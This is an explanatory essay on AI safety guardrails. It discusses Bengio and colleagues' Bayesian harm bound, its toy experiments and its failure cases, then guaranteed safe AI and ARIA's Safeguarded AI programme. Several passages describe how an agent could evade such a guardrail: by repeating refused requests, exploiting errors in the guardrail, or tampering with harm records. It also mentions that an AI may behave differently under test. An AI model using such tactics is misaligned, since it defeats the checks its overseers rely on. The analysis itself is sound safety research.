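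Part of this gap comes from how people measure task length. The professionals METR timed had never seen its tasks before, while a company's own staff know its software. A task that takes a newcomer two hours may take an experienced employee 20 minutes. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts this effect at up to a factor of ten, which would still leave a three- to fourfold gap. A company setting a limit would therefore do better to time its own staff on its own tasks than to use METR's figure.

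METR accepts much of this criticism. It compares its human times to those of a new employee or a freelancer, and reports that agents do worse on messy tasks and when people judge the whole result rather than automatic tests scoring it. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. In METR's January reply to misreadings of its work (METR, 2026), one of the main authors says that many people overstate how precise the measurements are, though he still believes in the core results.

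METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Its November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), also covers work that requires judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

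The same summary reports that models have improved at designing evaluations, from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5. These grades depend on what METR's researchers consider good enough. To use them in an operating region, a company would have to decide which grade counts as a pass, then check that different reviewers give the same work the same grade.

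## Guardrails that sample hypotheses about the world

A limit on task length treats all tasks of the same length alike, although one half-hour task may be harmless and another may delete a customer's records. The alternative is to check each action just before the AI system takes it. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that estimates how likely a proposed action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. This program checks actions during operation because nobody can test an AI system beforehand on every possible input. Bengio and colleagues presented the work at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in 2025.

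The guardrail uses theories in place of parameter values. A theory, τ (tau), describes how the system's surroundings behave, precisely enough to give a probability for every observation and for harm. Each theory has a posterior probability, as a parameter value does. The operating condition is the current situation together with the proposed action, and the specification is that the probability of harm stays below a threshold, C. The safe region is the set of situation and action pairs that the guardrail accepts. The program checks one pair at a time and does not map the whole region.

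The theories will often disagree about how likely an action is to cause harm. Bengio and colleagues compare them to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which one. If the members vote, the majority can overrule the one who correctly predicts harm. If they always follow the most pessimistic member, their estimate of harm is never lower than the correct member's, but in a large committee someone will object to nearly every action. As a compromise, Bengio and colleagues propose following the most pessimistic member whose theory is still plausible given the data. This resembles the set-membership test, which requires success for every plausible parameter value.

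### Two bounds on the probability of harm

The simpler of the two main results is for independent data, where every observation comes from the same unchanging distribution. The guardrail finds the theory with the largest product

(posterior probability of τ) × (probability of harm under τ)

and uses that theory's probability of harm as its estimate. Once there are enough data, this estimate is at least as high as the true probability of harm.

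The proof relies on the posterior probability of the true theory approaching 1 as data accumulate, so that it eventually exceeds that of any other theory. The guardrail picks the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and probability of harm, so this product is at least as large as the true theory's. Since the picked theory's posterior probability is no higher than the true theory's, its probability of harm must be at least as high. For example, if the true theory has a posterior probability of 0.6 and a probability of harm of 0.1, a theory with a posterior probability of 0.2 can only be picked if its probability of harm is at least 0.3.

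This argument works only if the list of theories is finite or countably infinite, the true theory is on the list with a prior probability above zero, and no two theories predict exactly the same observations. The result also gives no bound on how much data is enough, so an operator cannot tell whether the guarantee has started to apply.

An AI system that acts rarely gets independent data, because its actions affect what it observes next. For this case, Bengio and colleagues rank the theories from most to least probable and keep a set of plausible ones. A theory belongs to the set if it has at least a fraction κ (kappa) of the combined posterior probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. The estimate is the highest probability of harm under any theory in the set. If

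κ < δ × (prior probability of the true theory),

then with probability at least 1 − δ (delta), the estimate is never below the true probability of harm, at any time or for any proposed action.

This works because bad luck is unlikely to lower the true theory's posterior probability very far. When the true theory generates the data, the expected value of 1 divided by that probability never rises from one observation to the next. Bengio and colleagues compare this quantity to the price of a share. If the price never rises in expectation, an investor has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying her money by 20, since otherwise she could profit on average by buying the share and waiting. In the same way, the true theory's posterior probability has at most a 5% chance of ever falling below a twentieth of its prior. A theory whose posterior probability stays above κ always belongs to the plausible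 set.

This second guarantee holds from the first observation, even if some theories predict the same data. But the operator has to choose κ without knowing which theory is true, so she needs a lower bound on the true theory's prior probability. If that bound is 1% and δ is 5%, κ has to be below 0.0005, and many false theories may stay in the set.

A weaker version of the bound does not require a plausible set. It divides the largest product by δ times the true theory's prior, which multiplies the product by 2,000 with the same numbers. A theory with a posterior probability of 0.9 and a harm probability of 0.1% then gives a bound of 1.8, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1.

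### A slot machine that explodes

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has a random subset of ten possible features, and a hidden list determines which features count toward the reward. The reward for pulling an arm is the number of its features on the list, plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each of the 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible lists is a theory, and all are equally likely at the start of a game.

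The machine explodes and ends the game if a single reward exceeds a fixed limit, set to the expected average reward of the best arm. The most profitable arms are therefore the most dangerous, which imitates a conflict between a user's profits and safety. Each pull has a 50% chance of causing an explosion if the arm's average reward equals the limit, a 16% chance if the average is 1 lower, and a 2.3% chance if it is 2 lower.

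A game lasts at most 25 turns. The agent chooses arms at random but favours those with a higher expected reward, and the guardrail removes any arm whose estimated probability of harm exceeds C. If no arm is left, the game ends. The researchers ran 10,000 games and compared several guardrails, including one with access to the hidden list.

| Basis of the harm estimate | Result |
|---|---|
| The true theory | Almost no explosions if C is small enough, but many at C = 0.1 |
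| Average over all theories, weighted by the posterior | No explosions at small C, but frequent ones at larger C; usually less reward than with the true theory |
| Theory with the largest product | About as cautious as the plausible set with a low κ |
| Plausible set, κ near 0 | Rejects almost every arm, so few explosions and little reward |
| Plausible set, medium κ | Similar to the average, sometimes with less reward and more explosions |
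| Plausible set, κ near 1 | Rarely rejects an arm, so frequent explosions |

Taking more risk increased the reward, but at C = 0.1 and a high κ, explosions ended so many games early that the reward began to fall.

Explosions still occurred at C = 0.1 even with perfect knowledge of the hidden list, because the threshold applies to each action separately. An agent that takes a 10% risk on each of 25 turns has a 93% chance of an explosion. To keep the risk for the whole game below 5%, C would have to be about 0.002.

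The theoretical guarantee requires a very low κ in this experiment because each theory has a prior probability of only about 0.001. For 95% confidence, κ must be below about 0.00005, and above about 0.001 there is no guarantee. In separate games with random actions and no explosions, a large κ gave estimates at least as high as the true risk much more often than the guarantee requires, but mainly because of the safer arms. For arms with a true risk of 50%, a large κ usually gave an estimate that was too low. Good overall results can therefore hide failures on the most dangerous actions, much as pooling the test drives hid the effect of glare.

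The experiment was also an easy case for the method. Bengio's *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* describes the simulations as toy settings in which a computer can do the Bayesian calculations exactly. The list of 1,024 theories always included the true one. Even so, the results do not show that the plausible set balances safety and reward better than the simple average.

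### When the true theory is missing

In a hypothetical example, an AI agent controls a chemical reactor, and harm means a batch boils over. The plant has run 1,000 batches between 40 and 70 °C, and three boiled over. The guardrail has three theories with equal priors and rejects any action with an estimated risk above 1%.

| Risk of boiling over, at any temperature | Posterior probability |
|---|---|
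| 0.1% | 14% |
| 0.3% | 53% |
| 0.5% | 33% |

The agent proposes a batch at 80 °C. The risk is at most 0.5% under every theory on the list, so each of the guardrails would allow it. But the true theory is not on the list. The true risk that a batch boils over is 0.3% up to 70 °C and 60% above that, where a second reaction starts.

Lowering κ doesn't help, because the plausible set already contains all three theories. More batches below 70 °C don't help either, because they would move the posterior towards the theory with a risk of 0.3%. That theory is exactly right at those temperatures, so no check on the data would reveal a problem, but it understates the risk at 80 °C by a factor of 200.

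Suppose someone adds the true theory with a prior of 0.1% and gives the other three 33.3% each. With the same 1,000 batches, the true theory's posterior probability is 0.16%.

| Basis of the harm estimate | Estimated risk at 80 °C | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all theories | 0.43% | Allow |
| Theory with the largest product | 0.5% | Allow |
| Plausible set, κ = 0.00004 | 60% | Refuse |

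Only the plausible set prevents the accident. The largest-product rule fails even though the true theory is on the list. Collecting more batches between 40 and 70 °C would never correct it, because the true theory and the 0.3% theory predict the same observations at those temperatures. The proof for independent data does not cover this case.

However, people can just as easily invent theories in which harmless actions are dangerous. If another theory with the same prior predicts that 60% of batches boil over below 40 °C, the guardrail also blocks cooling the reactor, even if cooling is safe. With enough theories like this, the agent could only repeat what the plant has already done. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor could show the agent harmless behaviour.

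They also acknowledge that both bounds require the true theory to have a prior probability above zero. They note that if the data are independent and the true theory is not listed, the posterior settles on the listed theories closest to it, as it did for the simple machine. The harm bound is then no longer guaranteed, because a theory can be close to the truth in what it predicts about the observations and far from it in what it predicts about harm.

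If two wrong theories are equally close to the truth, the posterior may never settle on either. Suppose a coin is fair, but the only listed theories give heads a probability of 60% or 40%. After 10,000 tosses, one side could easily be ahead by 100. That lead favours one theory over the other by a factor of more than 10¹⁷, but with enough further tosses the posterior will come to favour the other.

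*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critical essay on the proposal, argues that the guarantee is circular because it assumes the true theory is on the list. Confirming that assumption would require confirming that the AI's model of the world is adequate, which is the safety problem the bound was supposed to solve. This is a serious objection for an AI system that can act almost anywhere. In a narrow setting such as the reactor, engineers can get evidence without relying on the list, for example by heating a small sample to 80 °C. The essay describes the mathematical gaps as workable and praises the paper for stating its assumptions openly.

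#### What counts as harm

Developers would need data about when harm occurs, but not a formal definition of harm. Bengio and colleagues leave collecting these data to future work. They also list as an open problem how to turn a safety rule in ordinary language into a statement that can be given a probability. One idea is to include several interpretations of the rule among the theories, so that the guardrail doesn't rely on a single interpretation that could be wrong.

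The data can also be misleading because they contain only recorded harm. Suppose one theory describes when harm occurs, and another describes when someone records it. As long as the records are accurate, the data don't favour either theory. If the AI system tampers with the records, the data start to favour the theory about records, under which hidden harm doesn't count.

If κ is low enough, both theories will probably stay in the plausible set until the records first fail. If the true theory also classifies tampering as harm, the guardrail can refuse the first attempt. Once an attempt succeeds, the data no longer come from an accurate record, and this protection is lost.

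### How many theories the computer has to sample

The slot machine example had so few theories that a computer could check them all. A realistic list of theories would be too long to check in full, so the guardrail would have to draw a sample from the posterior for each proposed action. That sample could easily miss an important theory with a low posterior probability, such as the true theory in the reactor example, at 0.16%.

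| Theories drawn | Probability of missing the true theory |
|---|---|
| 59 | 91% |
| 100 | 85% |
| 1,000 | 21% |
| 1,900 | 5% |

Fifty-nine draws are still enough for Wilks's 95/95 guarantee, but the 5% of the posterior the guarantee leaves out may contain a theory that predicts a disaster.

The guarantee for dependent data allows the true theory's posterior probability to fall to a twentieth of its prior. With a prior of 0.1%, the guardrail would then need about 60,000 draws to have a 95% chance of drawing the true theory. With a prior of one in a million, it would need 60 million, which would take almost 17 hours per action at a millisecond per draw. The 5% chance of missing the theory adds to the 5% that the guarantee already allows.

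An agent can make a wrong approval more likely by repeating a refused request. If the guardrail draws 1,000 new theories each time, the batch at 80 °C has a 21% chance of being allowed on one attempt and a 90% chance of being allowed at least once in ten. Using the same draws for every request removes the benefit of asking again, but if those draws miss the true theory, the guardrail will allow the batch every time.

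Searching for dangerous theories directly is more efficient. If the computer could draw theories in proportion to their posterior probability times the probability of harm they predict, the true theory would make up 22% of the draws instead of 0.16%. Twenty draws would then miss it less than 1% of the time. But the computer still needs a way to find such theories.

Bengio and colleagues hope to train a neural network to do this, so that most of the computation happens before the system is in use. They expect finding the plausible set to be much harder than approximating the posterior alone. A trained network also makes errors, and the agent proposing the actions might learn to exploit them. These errors are harder to measure and reduce than random sampling error.

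### Theories that cover part of the world

In *Partial Bayesian Models for Guaranteed Safe AI*, Burgess and Cohen try to weaken the demanding requirement that one theory describe everything correctly. They use partial models, which make predictions in some situations and none in others. For example, a weather model makes predictions only when the next observation is about the weather. People could then build and check models of different parts of the world separately.

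Burgess reports a proof that if the collection contains an accurate partial model, the combined predictions become accurate in the situations where that model is active. Burgess also aims to extend the harm bound to partial models, but some of the proofs are unfinished.

In the reactor example, an accurate model of what happens above 70 °C would be enough, without a correct theory of the whole plant. This is a considerable improvement, but someone still has to think of the second reaction. The combined predictions also become accurate only with experience, and the plant has none at 80 °C, so the result offers little protection for the first batch.

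### Guaranteed safe AI

Bengio's guardrail is one version of a broader approach that *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls guaranteed safe AI. The approach has three components. A world model predicts how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. In the guardrail, these are the posterior over theories, the definition of harm and the bound.

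Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone are not enough, because testers can miss serious faults and an AI system may behave differently when it recognises a test. They compare AI with bridge building, where about 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, but better theoretical understanding later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models from level 0, where there is no model, to level 5, where the specification holds in every possible world. A posterior over learned theories is normally at level 2. It could reach level 4 if experts verified that the theories are consistent with the laws of physics.

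Human behaviour is especially hard to predict, so they suggest that a world model could list everything a person might do without assigning probabilities. The verifier would then have to show the system is safe whatever the person does. Like the box in a flexibility test, this needs no probability distribution but can make the result very cautious.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a world model can include its own uncertainty, in reply to the common objection that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. If the model has at most a probability ε (epsilon) of being wrong at each step, a plan with n steps that is safe according to the model is safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an ε of 0.1% and 1,000 steps, that bound is only 37%. The formula is useful only if someone knows ε, and in the reactor example nothing in the data indicated its value.

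They also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated dangerous plans would need accurate predictions, so accurate models must be possible. That may be true, but human experts might not be able to read or check the AI's own model. Their most convincing reply is that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

### ARIA's programme

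The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to build such a system with its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. In the programme's original plan, *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) criticises tests that try only a finite set of questions. He wanted a guarantee that the probability of unsafe behaviour would be below a stated limit for every member of an infinite family of plausible starting conditions.

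This is stricter than a probabilistic safe region at a level of 0.95, which can include conditions that fail for 5% of the plausible parameter values. Sampling cannot provide such a guarantee, because no sample covers an infinite family, but a proof sometimes can. For example, the truck's stopping distance rises with speed and falls with friction. To show that it stops within 50 metres at every speed up to 80 km/h and every friction between 0.6 and 0.8, we only need to check 80 km/h at a friction of 0.6, where it stops in 42 metres.

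Neural networks are rarely this simple. Dalrymple therefore planned a "gatekeeper" that would use AI to build models of the surroundings and search for proofs. A separate program would check the proofs. The aim was to demonstrate this in at least one narrow area, such as balancing an electricity grid or planning clinical trials. In April 2025, the University of Oxford (2025) reported that nine UK teams would work on applications.

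The programme has since changed direction. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple wrote that ARIA had cancelled its search for a team to develop the machine learning because AI had improved faster than he expected, and he thought many of the necessary capabilities would soon exist anyway. Nora Ammann, who has succeeded him as director, states in the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that the £18 million for that work went to software tools for mathematical modelling and proof. She also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before.

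According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. It is spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help prove that software and hardware are secure, and a separate team will attack each verified system to look for weaknesses. The lack of a theory may be less of a problem in cybersecurity than in a chemical plant, because the code is available in full and has a precise meaning. The proofs still depend on assumptions about the hardware and what attackers can do.

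The revised plan also includes monitors that compare new observations with the mathematical model while a system is running. In the reactor example, a monitor would probably detect that a theory was missing after one or two batches at 80 °C, since batches would boil over far more often than predicted. But the first accident might already have happened by then.

ARIA has dropped the planned second phase of the applications work outside cybersecurity, but existing projects can run to their scheduled end. In one of them, AstraZeneca and the University of Birmingham are working on drug manufacturing, where companies already use models to define design spaces. The university's *Safeguarded AI TA3* entry lists the project as active from 27 January 2025 to 30 November 2027 but gives no methods, results or publications.

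A related project on drug supply chains has published more. In a report released by ARIA, the team describes more than a hundred interviews with over 80 professionals at more than 40 companies. The team also built mathematical models of supply chain processes with the University of Oxford and other ARIA-funded researchers. This is groundwork for a world model and a specification, but a verifier would still have to show that an AI system meets that specification.
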